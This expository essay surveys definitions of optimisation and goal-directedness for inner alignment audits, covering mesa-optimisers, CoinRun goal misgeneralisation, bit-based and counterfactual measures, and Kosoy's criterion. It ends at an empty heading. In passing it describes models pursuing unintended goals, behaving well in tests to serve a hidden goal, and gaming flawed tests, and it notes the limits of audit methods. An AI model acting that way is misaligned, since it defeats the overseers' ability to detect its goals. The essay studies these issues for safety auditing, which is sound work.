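# Defining optimisation and goal-directedness in trained AI systems, and testing for them in audits

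## Why an audit needs a definition of an optimiser

In AI safety research, an optimiser is a system that steers towards outcomes that rank high on some objective, and an objective is any ranking or scoring of outcomes. A chess program that searches for winning moves is a standard example. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour or workings serve to bring about some outcome. Both ideas matter for neural networks because a network's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line, so the network may itself be an optimiser, with an objective its developers never chose. An inner alignment audit examines a trained model to find out whether it pursues a goal of its own, and if so, which one. Auditors have to know what would count as finding such a goal before they can look for it, and existing definitions conflict on some simple cases.

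### How training selects a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers do not set these numbers by hand. They choose a score, such as how well the network predicts the next word of a text or how many points it earns in a game, and an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to improve that score. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. For a network with parameters θ and an error score L(θ), it works out how L would change if each parameter moved slightly, moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers L, and does this over and over:

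θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and η sets the step size. The rule doesn't specify how the network should achieve a good score. A memorised table, a set of rules of thumb and a planning procedure score equally well if they give the same outputs on the training data. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's account of research on its own models, language models learn their own strategies during training, and these "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

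*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms for this situation. The training process is the base optimiser, since it searches through possible parameters for ones that score well. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is used as the opposite of *meta*, meaning below instead of above), and the objective it pursues is its mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not a small agent inside it. Inner alignment is agreement between the training objective and the objective that the trained model pursues. Outer alignment is agreement between the training objective and what the developers want. Even with a perfect training objective, developers could end up with a model that pursues something else.

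Why would training produce an optimiser at all? Hubinger and colleagues expected it mainly on varied tasks, and they offered a toy model. Suppose a task comes in N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, meaning the rule by which a system turns what it observes into actions. The base optimiser has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It can use the whole budget to tune the network in advance, or it can use f(x) of it to build a network that performs x bits of optimisation for itself each time it meets a situation. The remainder, P − f(x), has to stretch over all N situations, while the x bits are available in full in every one. Each situation therefore gets

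(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this sum largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N, so it pays to build in more optimisation until one further bit costs N bits of the budget. If each bit costs more than the last, a more varied task yields a network that does more optimising of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call several of the assumptions questionable, and whether gradient descent can reach such a network by small improvements is a further problem. The model gives a reason to look for mesa-optimisers. It cannot tell anyone whether a particular network is one, and the same paper concedes that this would be hard to judge while "there is no general and precise definition" of an optimiser.

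### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known early experiment on the gap between training objective and learned behaviour used CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and the obstacles in between kill on contact. The agent receives a reward only for collecting the coin.

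In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to new conditions but its apparent goal turns out to be the wrong one. Collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the score could not favour either, and the agent seems to have picked up whichever was easier to learn. The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training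 was enough to make the agent go after coins anywhere.

The failure is easy to miss if one only counts successes, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, rather than an interest in coins.

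Even "it runs to the end" is ambiguous, because the agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall that closes each level. Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, a second component of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change its estimates. The critic and the component that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

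Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation and that goal misgeneralisation can happen without it. A network that had learned little more than "go right, and jump when something is in the way" could produce the same runs as one that plans a route to the right-hand edge.

### What the designer's intent leaves open

The people who trained the CoinRun agent rewarded only coins. The same reward could have produced an agent that had learned to seek coins, so an auditor cannot tell from the reward which of the two they are examining. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is *optimised to do* from what it *optimises for*, if it optimises for anything. An image classifier has a purpose in the first sense but does not generally pursue a goal in the second, and the same is true of a bottle cap. Once training stops, the training objective no longer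 affects the model's outputs, which depend on the parameters and the input. Two networks with identical parameters will act identically, even if one was rewarded for coins during training and the other for walls.

Even knowing exactly what training rewarded does not settle what motivates a model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats training as a process that strengthens whatever internal patterns cause rewarded behaviour. Under this process, several very different motivations share the top score. A model might seek reward for its own sake. It might pursue some distant end, and seek reward because that keeps it in use long enough to achieve it. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. The motivation the developers intended may do worse than any of these. If some of the automatic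 tests in a coding task are wrong, for instance, a model that cares only about correct code scores lower than one that also passes the wrong tests. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that models that behave almost identically in training can behave radically differently in use. This argument rests on a causal diagram that, as the follow-up acknowledges, leaves out how a model's own reflection might affect its motives, but CoinRun already shows the basic ambiguity on a small scale.

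Training history is still useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's goal, but auditors have to test those hypotheses on the model itself. An auditor who knew that the coin had always been at the right-hand end would have known which experiment to run first.

### Whether, for what, and how strongly

The question "Does this model have a goal of its own?" combines three questions that an auditor has to distinguish: whether the model optimises anything, what it optimises for, and how strongly it does so.

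The CoinRun experiments showed much about what the agent's behaviour tends towards, but not whether the agent optimises. Conversely, an auditor might find a clear planning procedure inside a network but be unable to tell what goal the plans serve. Finding an objective that fits the behaviour also doesn't prove that there is an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues point out that every system, even a brick, perfectly maximises the objective that assigns 1 to what the system in fact does and 0 to anything else.

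It is easy to confuse how strongly a model pursues a goal with how able it is to reach it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate grid mazes to a goal square. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. This drop need not mean that the model was less goal-directed on larger grids, which may simply have been harder. Another set of mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its moves towards the key could reflect a weak second goal or a mere distraction, and a yes-or-no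 definition cannot capture that difference in degree.

### The kinds of test

A behavioural test uses only a system's inputs, outputs and effects. Examples include counting coins and comparing a model's moves with the shortest route through a maze. A white-box test uses the model's weights or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs.

One common white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a model's activations. Arghal and colleagues trained one to report what stood in each square of the maze, and it was right about 70% of the time. To go further, a tester can make a causal intervention, changing one part of the system or its surroundings and observing what changes as a result. Moving the coin was an intervention on the surroundings. A tester can also intervene inside the model by overwriting activations with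 those from a different situation. In a preliminary experiment, Arghal and colleagues overwrote a single layer at the positions where they had read out the maze, and the model's moves did not change. They got an effect only by overwriting all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. An auditor may therefore be able to read information with a probe without being able to show that the model uses it.

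The tests auditors can run depend on the access the developer gives them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, auditors can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access covers everything, including the ability to train the model further. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code and internal test results. As of January 2024, the publicly known external audits of leading proprietary models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation.

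### What a usable definition has to do

From all this one can draw up a list of requirements for a definition that is to serve in an audit.

1. It makes no appeal to what the designers intended. Intent may suggest where to look, but the verdict has to rest on the system and its effects.
2. It sorts the clear cases correctly. Gradient descent and a chess program that searches through moves are optimisers, while a bottle cap and a lookup table are not. On a thermostat, where intuitions differ, a definition may go either way.
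3. An auditor can check it with the access available. A definition in terms of internal search is of little direct use to someone who can only send queries, and one that requires a comparison with every possible policy may be beyond anyone's computing power.
4. Its verdict holds outside the conditions of the test. An agent that seeks coins only while they lie at the right-hand end should not pass as a coin-seeker.
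5. Ideally, it gives a verdict before anyone runs the system in earnest, since a main reason for asking is to decide whether to run it.

These requirements are in tension. Behavioural tests need the least access, but they are weak on the fourth requirement. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations*, a 2026 forum post, notes that two systems can behave identically on almost every ordinary input and still pursue different objectives. Arghal and colleagues raise the harder case of a model that has the wrong goal and behaves well in tests because that serves its goal. The fifth requirement favours definitions that an auditor could apply to the weights alone, but researchers still find it hard to say what a network's weights compute.

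Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measurement starts from a formal model of agents and goals, and the result only shows how well the system fits that model. For example, the goal of a mouse heading for a piece of cheese could be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The CoinRun agent raises the same difficulty, because "move right" and "reach the wall" both fit its ordinary runs. But the experimenters could separate these two descriptions by letting the character through the wall. When rival descriptions of a goal predict different behaviour in a situation that someone can build, the dispute is empirical. The objection still holds in part, because such a test can only compare the goals an auditor has thought of, and the system's actual goal may not be among them.

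## Definitions that compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise

An obvious way to find out whether a system steers towards an outcome is to take the system away and see whether the outcome still comes about. Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, states the definition behind this test in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*: a system optimises for a goal if and only if the goal reaches a higher value than it would if the system did not exist or if someone had randomly scrambled it. A graded version is more useful, because almost everything makes a slight difference to almost everything else. Let u be an objective that gives every outcome a score. A system S then optimises u to the extent that

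Δ(u) = E[u | S as it is] − E[u | S absent, or acting at random]

is large, where E stands for the average over chance events. The second term is the baseline, the comparison case against which one measures the optimisation.

Filan states the definition in order to reject it, but it meets two of the requirements for use in an audit. It doesn't depend on what the designers intended, and anyone who can run the same situation with and without the system can estimate Δ without looking inside the system. However, it doesn't exclude the brick that perfectly maximises the objective "do what this brick does", since that objective would score 0 without the brick. Any workable version therefore has to limit which objectives count, usually to ones with a short description.

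### Optimisation in bits

The size of Δ depends on the units of u, so nobody can compare the figures for two different objectives. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, avoided units by using only a ranking of outcomes. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

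OP(x) = −log₂( |{x′ : x′ ⪰ x}| / |Ω| )

Here Ω is the set of possible outcomes, and x′ ⪰ x means that x′ ranks at least as high as x. If a system achieves the second best of eight outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good, so the system scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when that share is tiny. For example, one would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

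Different outcomes may tie in the ranking. Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of three coin flips ranked by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, two heads score 1 bit because four of the eight possible sequences have at least two heads, and one head scores 0.19 bits.

A positive score doesn't by itself show that a system is an optimiser, because a system that picks one of eight ranked outcomes at random averages about 1.09 bits. Altair therefore prefers to measure change over time, subtracting the starting state's bits from the final state's. A system that moves from the fifth best of eight states to the second best gains log₂(5/2), or 1.32 bits, and one that moves down the ranking gets a negative score.

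Counting also treats all outcomes as equally likely, which they rarely are. Yudkowsky allowed for other ways of weighing the outcomes, and explained the score as the surprise one would feel at the result if no optimisation were going on. With a default distribution p, which gives the probability of each outcome without the system, the measure becomes

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(x′), summed over all x′ ⪰ x

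The two versions can give very different numbers. If a robot tidies a room that can only be tidy or untidy, counting gives 1 bit, because one of the two outcomes is good enough. But if the room would have ended up tidy without the robot only once in 2,048 times, the second version gives 11 bits. In other cases counting gives the larger number. Suppose one button brings about the best of a billion possible worlds and another produces a taco. Pressing the first is worth about 30 bits by counting. If the default is a random press, the best world already had a probability of one half, so the second version gives 1 bit. The second version fits the counterfactual account better, because p describes what would have happened otherwise.

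Yudkowsky took a high score as strong evidence that an optimiser was at work. A commenter on the post objected that this repeats a familiar mistake with statistical tests. The score gives the probability of doing at least this well without an optimiser, but an investigator also needs the probability of the observed result if there is one. If every optimiser under consideration would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 times.

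### Inferring a goal with Bayes' theorem

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, offered a formula that weighs a result under rival hypotheses about the goal. The paper's purpose is ethical: Oesterheld wanted to define what the things in a physical world want, so that one could add up their wants. The world in question is a cellular automaton, typically a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule, and a structure is any pattern of cells in some region of it. The degree to which u is the goal of a structure *str* that exists at time *i* is

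P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i)

P(u) is how plausible the objective is before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests assigning lower probabilities to objectives with longer descriptions. P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen this structure. The denominator is the overall probability of the structure.

The term P(str@i | u) makes the comparison with what would have happened otherwise. These probabilities add up to 1 over all the structures the agent might have chosen, so a structure gets a high value only if few others would serve u as well. Suppose 1,000 structures could fill a region, of which 900 serve objective A equally well and one serves objective B. If that one also serves A, its probability is 1/900 given A and close to 1 given B. If both objectives were equally plausible beforehand, B is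 now about 900 times as probable as A. Oesterheld's example is entropy, a physical measure of disorder. Entropy rises almost everywhere, with or without a given structure, so its rise near a machine is no sign that the machine has the goal of increasing entropy. The brick's tailor-made objective also gets a low probability, because its description is so long.

Oesterheld concedes that the prior probabilities are subjective and that "rational choice" is hard to formalise. The formula also poses a problem for audits, because it equates a structure's goal with the goal of a hypothetical entity that chose the structure. Someone who wanted to keep water in a bottle might well choose a bottle cap, so the formula can assign that goal to the cap. Hubinger and colleagues would say that the cap is optimised to keep the water in but does not optimise for it, a distinction Oesterheld's formula does not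 make.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan used the bottle cap in 2018 as a counterexample to the whole family of definitions, and credited the idea to a conversation with the researcher Abram Demski. A cap screwed onto a bottle of water makes the water much more likely to stay in. If someone removes the cap, loosens it or makes a hole in it, the water will probably evaporate or spill. If 99% of capped bottles and 1% of open ones still hold their water after a year, then Δ is 0.98, and each full capped bottle scores 6.6 bits, more than twice the score for the best of eight outcomes. Yet the cap is a rigid object that stays where someone put it, and the person who designed it did the optimising.

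*Defining optimization*, an entry in the research group Dovetail's wiki, still lists the cap among the difficult cases and notes that no formal definition of an optimising system is generally accepted.

One reply draws on a condition that Yudkowsky had already attached to the measure, that we should call something an optimiser only if no better description is available. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it *wants* to land heads adds nothing. Likewise, "a rigid object of this shape" describes everything the cap does.

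Filan accepts that this excludes the cap but is uneasy that it may exclude too much. A system may fall short of its goal in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, and it seems odd that this should stop it from being an optimiser. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the condition depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind might model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine. One commenter on the 2008 post concluded that playing checkers requires no optimisation now that a program can play it provably correctly. Another replied that producing a known solution can still have required optimisation.

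This matters for neural networks because anyone who has the weights can compute every output exactly. If a "better description" is one that predicts the behaviour, the weights will always be enough, and no network will count as an optimiser. The reply is stronger if "better" means shorter, because a list of billions of weights is long, and a statement of the network's goal might describe its behaviour much more briefly.

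Filan's second example, the liver, is meant to withstand this reply. A liver is complex and has no simple mechanical description. Without it, or with one that behaved very differently, its owner would die and earn nothing, so the owner's bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of the body works, it is also hard to think of anything the liver could do that would raise the balance much further. It still seems wrong to call the liver an optimiser of bank balances. It breaks down waste products, makes proteins and supplies chemicals for digestion. Its link to money exists because evolution selected for bodies that survive and reproduce, and a living body can earn an income.

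A commenter proposed keeping the comparison but drawing a different conclusion from it. If an objective is achieved much better with a system than without it, the system is "downstream from an optimiser" of that objective. This seems right for the bottle cap, which came from a designer who wanted the water to stay in. Filan answered that the revised criterion is still too broad. There would be no Holiday Inns without the Earth's crust or natural selection, so both would count as downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. Likewise, the liver would count as downstream from an optimiser of its owner's income.

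The commenter added that the system must also come causally after the optimiser. This excludes the Earth's crust, which is older than any hotelier. But applying the condition requires already knowing that there is an optimiser of the right objective somewhere in the system's past, so comparing outcomes is no longer enough by itself. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* raises a similar puzzle about the Bible. The world would look different without it, but should the optimisation be attributed to the book or to its writers?

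An inner alignment audit tries to determine whether a trained network is itself an optimiser. Even a perfected "downstream" criterion would not help with this, because every trained network is downstream from gradient descent, which is an optimiser.

Another suggestion is to look at how an effect comes about and favour the earlier steps. The liver affects the bank balance only through its owner's health, so health is the better candidate for its objective. On its own, though, this rule would make the liver's immediate chemical effects its objective, and every object would count as an optimiser of exactly what it does. The rule therefore has to be balanced by another, such as a preference for objectives that are simple to describe. How simple "health" or "detoxification" is depends on the vocabulary one starts with, so a doctor and a layperson might choose different objectives. A separate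 reply, that a cap stops working once its surroundings change, leads to a different kind of definition.

### The Go player with a master behind them

The cap and the liver show that making a difference is not enough to be an optimiser. Filan later gives an example of an optimiser that fails to make the right difference, based on a type of thought experiment that philosophers call a Frankfurt case. In one such case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. Alice could not have avoided shooting Bob, yet she seems responsible for it.

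In Filan's version, a competent Go player imagines the results of various moves and chooses those that make victory more likely. The Go master Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind the player and will take over if the player starts making terrible moves, dies or vanishes. Suppose the player wins 70% of games and Shin would win 95%. Removing or scrambling the player then raises their side's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. By the counterfactual definition, the player does not optimise for winning, and would even count as optimising for a loss, although they are literally searching for winning moves.

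A commenter on the post defended the definition, arguing that someone who cared only about their side's victory would hand the game to Shin, so playing on is a real failure to optimise that goal. The player might be optimising for something else, such as winning by themselves or having fun. To avoid inventing a goal to fit every behaviour, the commenter would allow only simple goals.

The commenter admits that the defence has trouble with ignorance. The player doesn't know that Shin is there. In the commenter's starker example, Alice has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her every possible proof that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, which she loves, but in fact it destroys them. A simple comparison of outcomes assigns her the goal of destroying paintings. To avoid this, one would have to average over the worlds Alice might be in, given what she has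 seen, and in most of those the button creates paintings. This averaging needs probabilities. If the observer supplies them, agents who start from different assumptions will look foolish. Using Alice's own means finding out what she believes, although the definition was supposed to need only outcomes.

The same structure occurs in ordinary engineering. If a company runs a model with an automatic fallback to a stronger one, switching off the first model may improve the results, whatever the first model was aiming at.

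### How the baseline changes the verdict

In the Go case, the same player making the same moves gets quite different scores depending on what we assume would happen without the player. In the table, the player wins 70% of games throughout, and the baseline figures are made up for illustration.

| What replaces the player | Wins in the baseline | Difference in winning rate | Bits for a win |
|---|---|---|---|
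| Nobody, so their side forfeits | 0% | +70 points | infinite |
| Random legal moves | 1 in a million | +70 points | 19.9 |
| An average player | 50% | +20 points | 1.0 |
| Shin Jinseo | 95% | −25 points | 0.07 |

The measure in bits is never negative, so a player who does worse than the replacement gets a score near zero rather than a negative score that would show this.

Two standard baselines are the model being absent and the model acting at random, and choosing one over the other can reverse the conclusion. For example, customer satisfaction might be 60 out of 100 when a model answers customers' emails, 60 when nobody replies, and 20 when customers receive random text. The model then has no effect on satisfaction compared with no reply, but looks like a strong optimiser of it compared with random text. Similarly, the CoinRun agent looks like a coin-seeker compared with a character that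 stands still, which would collect hardly any randomly placed coins. It looks much less like one compared with the experiment's baseline agent, which collected almost as many coins.

Altair accepts this dependence as part of the concept. Suppose space probes land on a planet under thick cloud and keep rolling into the same few places. This would surprise an observer who expects a smooth planet, but not one who knows the surface is covered in craters. For a rocket that brings samples home, the default could be that the samples end up anywhere in the surrounding space, anywhere the energy in the fuel could take them, or on any orbit through the launch site with that energy. The more the observer assumes, the fewer bits of optimisation are attributed to the rocket. In a companion piece, *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), Altair suggests subtracting the average improvement over many starting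 points. A probe in a crater then scores about zero, because any other probe would also have rolled down.

Critics object that this makes optimisation depend on what the observer knows. Someone who knew everything would expect the robot to tidy the room, so nothing would surprise them. But the default distribution describes the room *without* the robot, so an observer who becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy should give the robot more bits. An experimenter can also avoid relying on beliefs by setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in only one.

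Deciding what the experimenter should hold fixed is harder. Suppose a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. To credit the friend with optimisation, the visitor has to imagine a car that turns at random and probably ends up somewhere else. This means removing the friend's aim while leaving the car, the roads and the traffic as they are, which is only possible after deciding which part is the optimiser. That decision is easy for a robot, but when a goal may be spread across a neural network, it is most of what the auditor was trying to find out. Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) considers the whole system together, so its definition doesn't require removing the aim.

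*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) considers using a fixed reference agent as the baseline, for instance one that always takes a "null action" and lets events run their course. This makes scores comparable, but someone still has to choose the agent and when to measure the outcome. A system that accepts losses now for gains later will score worse if the outcome is measured early than if it is measured late. A ranking of states is also not always enough to compare agents whose outcomes vary. If one agent reaches the best and third-best states equally often, while another nearly always reaches the second-best and occasionally the fourth, which does better depends on how far apart the states are in value.

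### Bringing in how much better one outcome is

Two 2023 posts on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this debate, tried to build such distances into a measure in bits. The aim was a universal unit like the one Claude Shannon's theory gave to the vague everyday notion of information. The posts use a default distribution p over outcomes, a distribution pₐ that results from action *a*, and a utility function u, which scores outcomes. In standard decision theory, an agent's choices between gambles fix its utilities only up to a choice of unit and zero point, much as with temperature scales. A score that changes when all utilities are multiplied by ten, or increased by five, therefore measures something arbitrary.

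The first post compared several candidate measures. Yudkowsky's measure passes this test because it uses only the ranking of outcomes, but for the same reason it ignores whether the second-best outcome is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. One variant weights each outcome by its utility above the worst outcome and calculates what share of the default total comes from results at least as good as the one achieved. Its score can depend on an outcome that has no chance of happening. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, the best one earns 0.14 bits. Adding an impossible fourth outcome worth −1,000 raises that score to 1.58 bits, although the post says such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low. The variant also gives the second best of three outcomes 0 bits however close it comes to the best, which defeats its purpose.

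Another candidate came from John Wentworth, who had shown how to turn any utility function into a probability distribution by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average number of bits needed to encode the outcome, using a code designed for that distribution. The equivalence is exact, but each bit saved equals one unit of utility, so the measure again depends on an arbitrary unit.

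The second post listed what a good measure should satisfy:

1. Small changes in p, pₐ or u never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying u by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to u leaves it unchanged.
4. If expected utility is the same as in the default case, the score is zero.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. If someone chooses between two actions by a lottery, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by the odds (convex-linearity).
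7. The measure is "interesting and not weird", meaning that it offers more than expected utility already does and has no brittleness of the kind just described.

The post proves that conditions 1 to 6 leave only one kind of measure. Condition 6 makes the total score an average of scores for single outcomes. By conditions 2 and 3, these outcome scores are the same for every equivalent version of u. Condition 5 means that they rank all gambles exactly as u does, and by a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two functions that do so can differ only in unit and zero point. Condition 4 fixes the zero point at the default expectation. What remains is expected utility in some standard unit. If the unit is the gap between the best and worst outcomes, for example, the score is

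OP = (E[u | pₐ] − E[u | p]) / (max u − min u)

This measure is the difference Δ used in the simplest counterfactual account, divided by a scale. The word "impossibility" slightly overstates the result, because the first six conditions are compatible with each other and the seventh is informal. A clever choice of unit might still make the measure interesting, but the post presents the theorem as moderately strong evidence that no unit will.

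So one of the conditions may have to go. Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, proposed a measure that drops the sixth. It scores an action by the smallest disturbance of the default distribution that would have produced results at least as good in expected utility:

OP⁺ = min D(p ‖ p′), over all p′ with E[u | p′] ≥ E[u | pₐ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. An action that changes the world drastically for a modest gain scores only what the modest gain required, and a second term handles losses. In the room example, suppose the room has a 50% chance of being tidy by default. A robot that raises this to 90% scores 0.74 bits. If a coin flip decides whether to switch the robot on, the chance of a tidy room is 70% and the score is 0.13 bits, well below the 0.37 that condition 6 would require. A robot that never fails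 scores infinity, which some may find weird enough to violate condition 7.

Yudkowsky's measure satisfies condition 6 but violates conditions 1, 4 and 5. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

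A reader of the second post doubted that conditions 4 and 5 were reasonable. Robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may bring in less money than a menial job, but it does not obviously take less optimisation. One of the post's authors replied that perhaps only useful optimisation should count. For an audit, the reader's objection seems stronger, because a model that takes elaborate and improbable steps for a tiny gain would score low under condition 5, even though an auditor would want to notice those steps.

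### Removing or scrambling a network

An auditor can compute the simple difference Δ fairly easily with a simulated environment to run the network in. They pick an outcome that software can score, run the environment many times with the network in control and many times with a replacement, and take the difference between the average scores. The replacement might do nothing, act at random, or be the same network with its weights shuffled, which is the only one of the three that requires access to the weights.

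Suppose the outcome occurs in 300 of 1,000 runs with the network and in 100 of 1,000 without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of under 2, and each occurrence scores about 3.3 bits. Rare outcomes are harder to measure. If the outcome never occurs in 1,000 baseline runs, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that its default probability is below about 0.3%. An occurrence would then score above 8 bits, with no upper limit.

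An auditor can also apply the same procedure to one part of the network at a time. Altair describes this for Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which simple patterns can build or destroy one another. One changes some cells, reruns the board, and locates the optimiser in the cells whose alteration ruins the result. This can identify the wrong cells if altering empty ones, which had no part in the optimising, creates a pattern that drifts across the board and destroys the real optimiser. Scrambling a network component could likewise do damage by sending meaningless inputs to the components that do the optimising, which is a reason to try several replacements.

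*Optimizer*, another entry in the Dovetail wiki, describes the opposite error. One can build a system whose result survives a change to any single part and disappears only when several parts change together. Testing the parts one by one would then find no optimiser, just as removing the Go player does not change the result when Shin is ready to step in.

Even a clean result shows only how much the outcome depends on the network, not whether the network pursues it. A speech recogniser that transcribes emergency calls may save many lives that would be lost if its weights were shuffled, but it does not aim to save lives. A network may also have a goal that it has had no opportunity to act on, in which case removing the network would not affect that outcome. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so removing the agent would have reduced the number of coins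 collected and the number of times the character reached the end by about the same amount. The auditor would have learned that the agent affected both, but not which of them, if either, it was pursuing.

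## Definitions that compare performance with other policies or with the system's own ability

Some definitions leave the system in place and compare its performance with that of other policies, or with the best the system could have done. If a policy does far better on some objective than almost any alternative would, it seems reasonable to say that it aims at that objective. But every policy is optimal for *some* objective.

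### The objective made to fit

For any policy π, however erratic, we can write an objective like the brick's "do what this brick does" that scores 1 if the system always acts as π would and 0 otherwise. We can also make π optimal by choosing the system's beliefs instead of its objective. If a system is certain that any departure from π leads to disaster, then π is its best policy for almost any objective. Every system therefore acts optimally for some objective, given some beliefs, so an auditor learns nothing from showing that a particular system does.

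It seems better to allow long objectives but penalise them for their length than to accept only objectives with short descriptions. Any fixed limit on length would be arbitrary, and a complicated system might really have a complicated goal.

### Kosoy's criterion

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, works out such a price in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a programme for a mathematical theory of agents. An objective earns bits if few other policies would do as well on it, and it costs as many bits as its description is long:

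g(π) = max over U and M of [ log₂( 1 / Pr(π′ does at least as well as π on U) ) − K(U, M) ]

U is a utility function over everything the system might observe and do. M represents the system's initial beliefs. Formally, it is a reference computer, and an environment is more probable if a short program on M can generate it. "At least as well" means that π′ has at least as high an expected utility as π under those beliefs. Pr is the probability that a randomly drawn policy π′ achieves this. The draw favours simple policies, and each extra bit in a policy's program roughly halves its chance of being drawn. K(U, M) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies both the objective and the beliefs. The first term is Yudkowsky's measure in bits, applied to policies instead of outcomes.

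Suppose a robot finds its way out of a maze, and its policy has a program of 30 bits. (These figures are made up, and real programs are much longer.)

| Candidate objective | Policies that do as well | Bits earned | Length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep moving | 1 in 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Reach the exit | 1 in a million | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Make exactly these moves | 1 in a billion | 30 | 31 | −1 |

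If these are the only candidates, the robot scores 12 bits, and "reach the exit" is the best guess at its goal. The made-to-fit objective scores the most bits before its description length is subtracted, since only this policy satisfies it. But describing that objective means describing the policy, so the subtraction leaves it with no bits.

This works only because the random draw favours simple policies. Suppose instead that all sequences of actions were equally likely, and a system with a 1,000-bit program made 10,000 yes-or-no decisions. A random sequence would match all of them with probability 2^−10,000, so the made-to-fit objective would gain 10,000 bits and lose only about 1,000. It would win easily, and its lead would grow with every further decision.

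The definition correctly excludes the bottle cap. Its policy is to do nothing whatever happens, which is about the simplest policy possible. A random draw would often produce that policy, so "keep the water in" scores very few bits, probably fewer than the bits needed to describe it. The liver is a harder case. Very few ways of releasing chemicals would keep a person alive, so "keep the owner alive" may well score more bits than its description takes. It should also beat "raise the owner's bank balance", which takes longer to describe and scores few extra bits. The liver would then count as an optimiser of survival, though not of money. Because the formula depends only on the policy, a huge lookup table that makes the same moves as a chess program gets the same score.

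### Where the criterion runs into trouble

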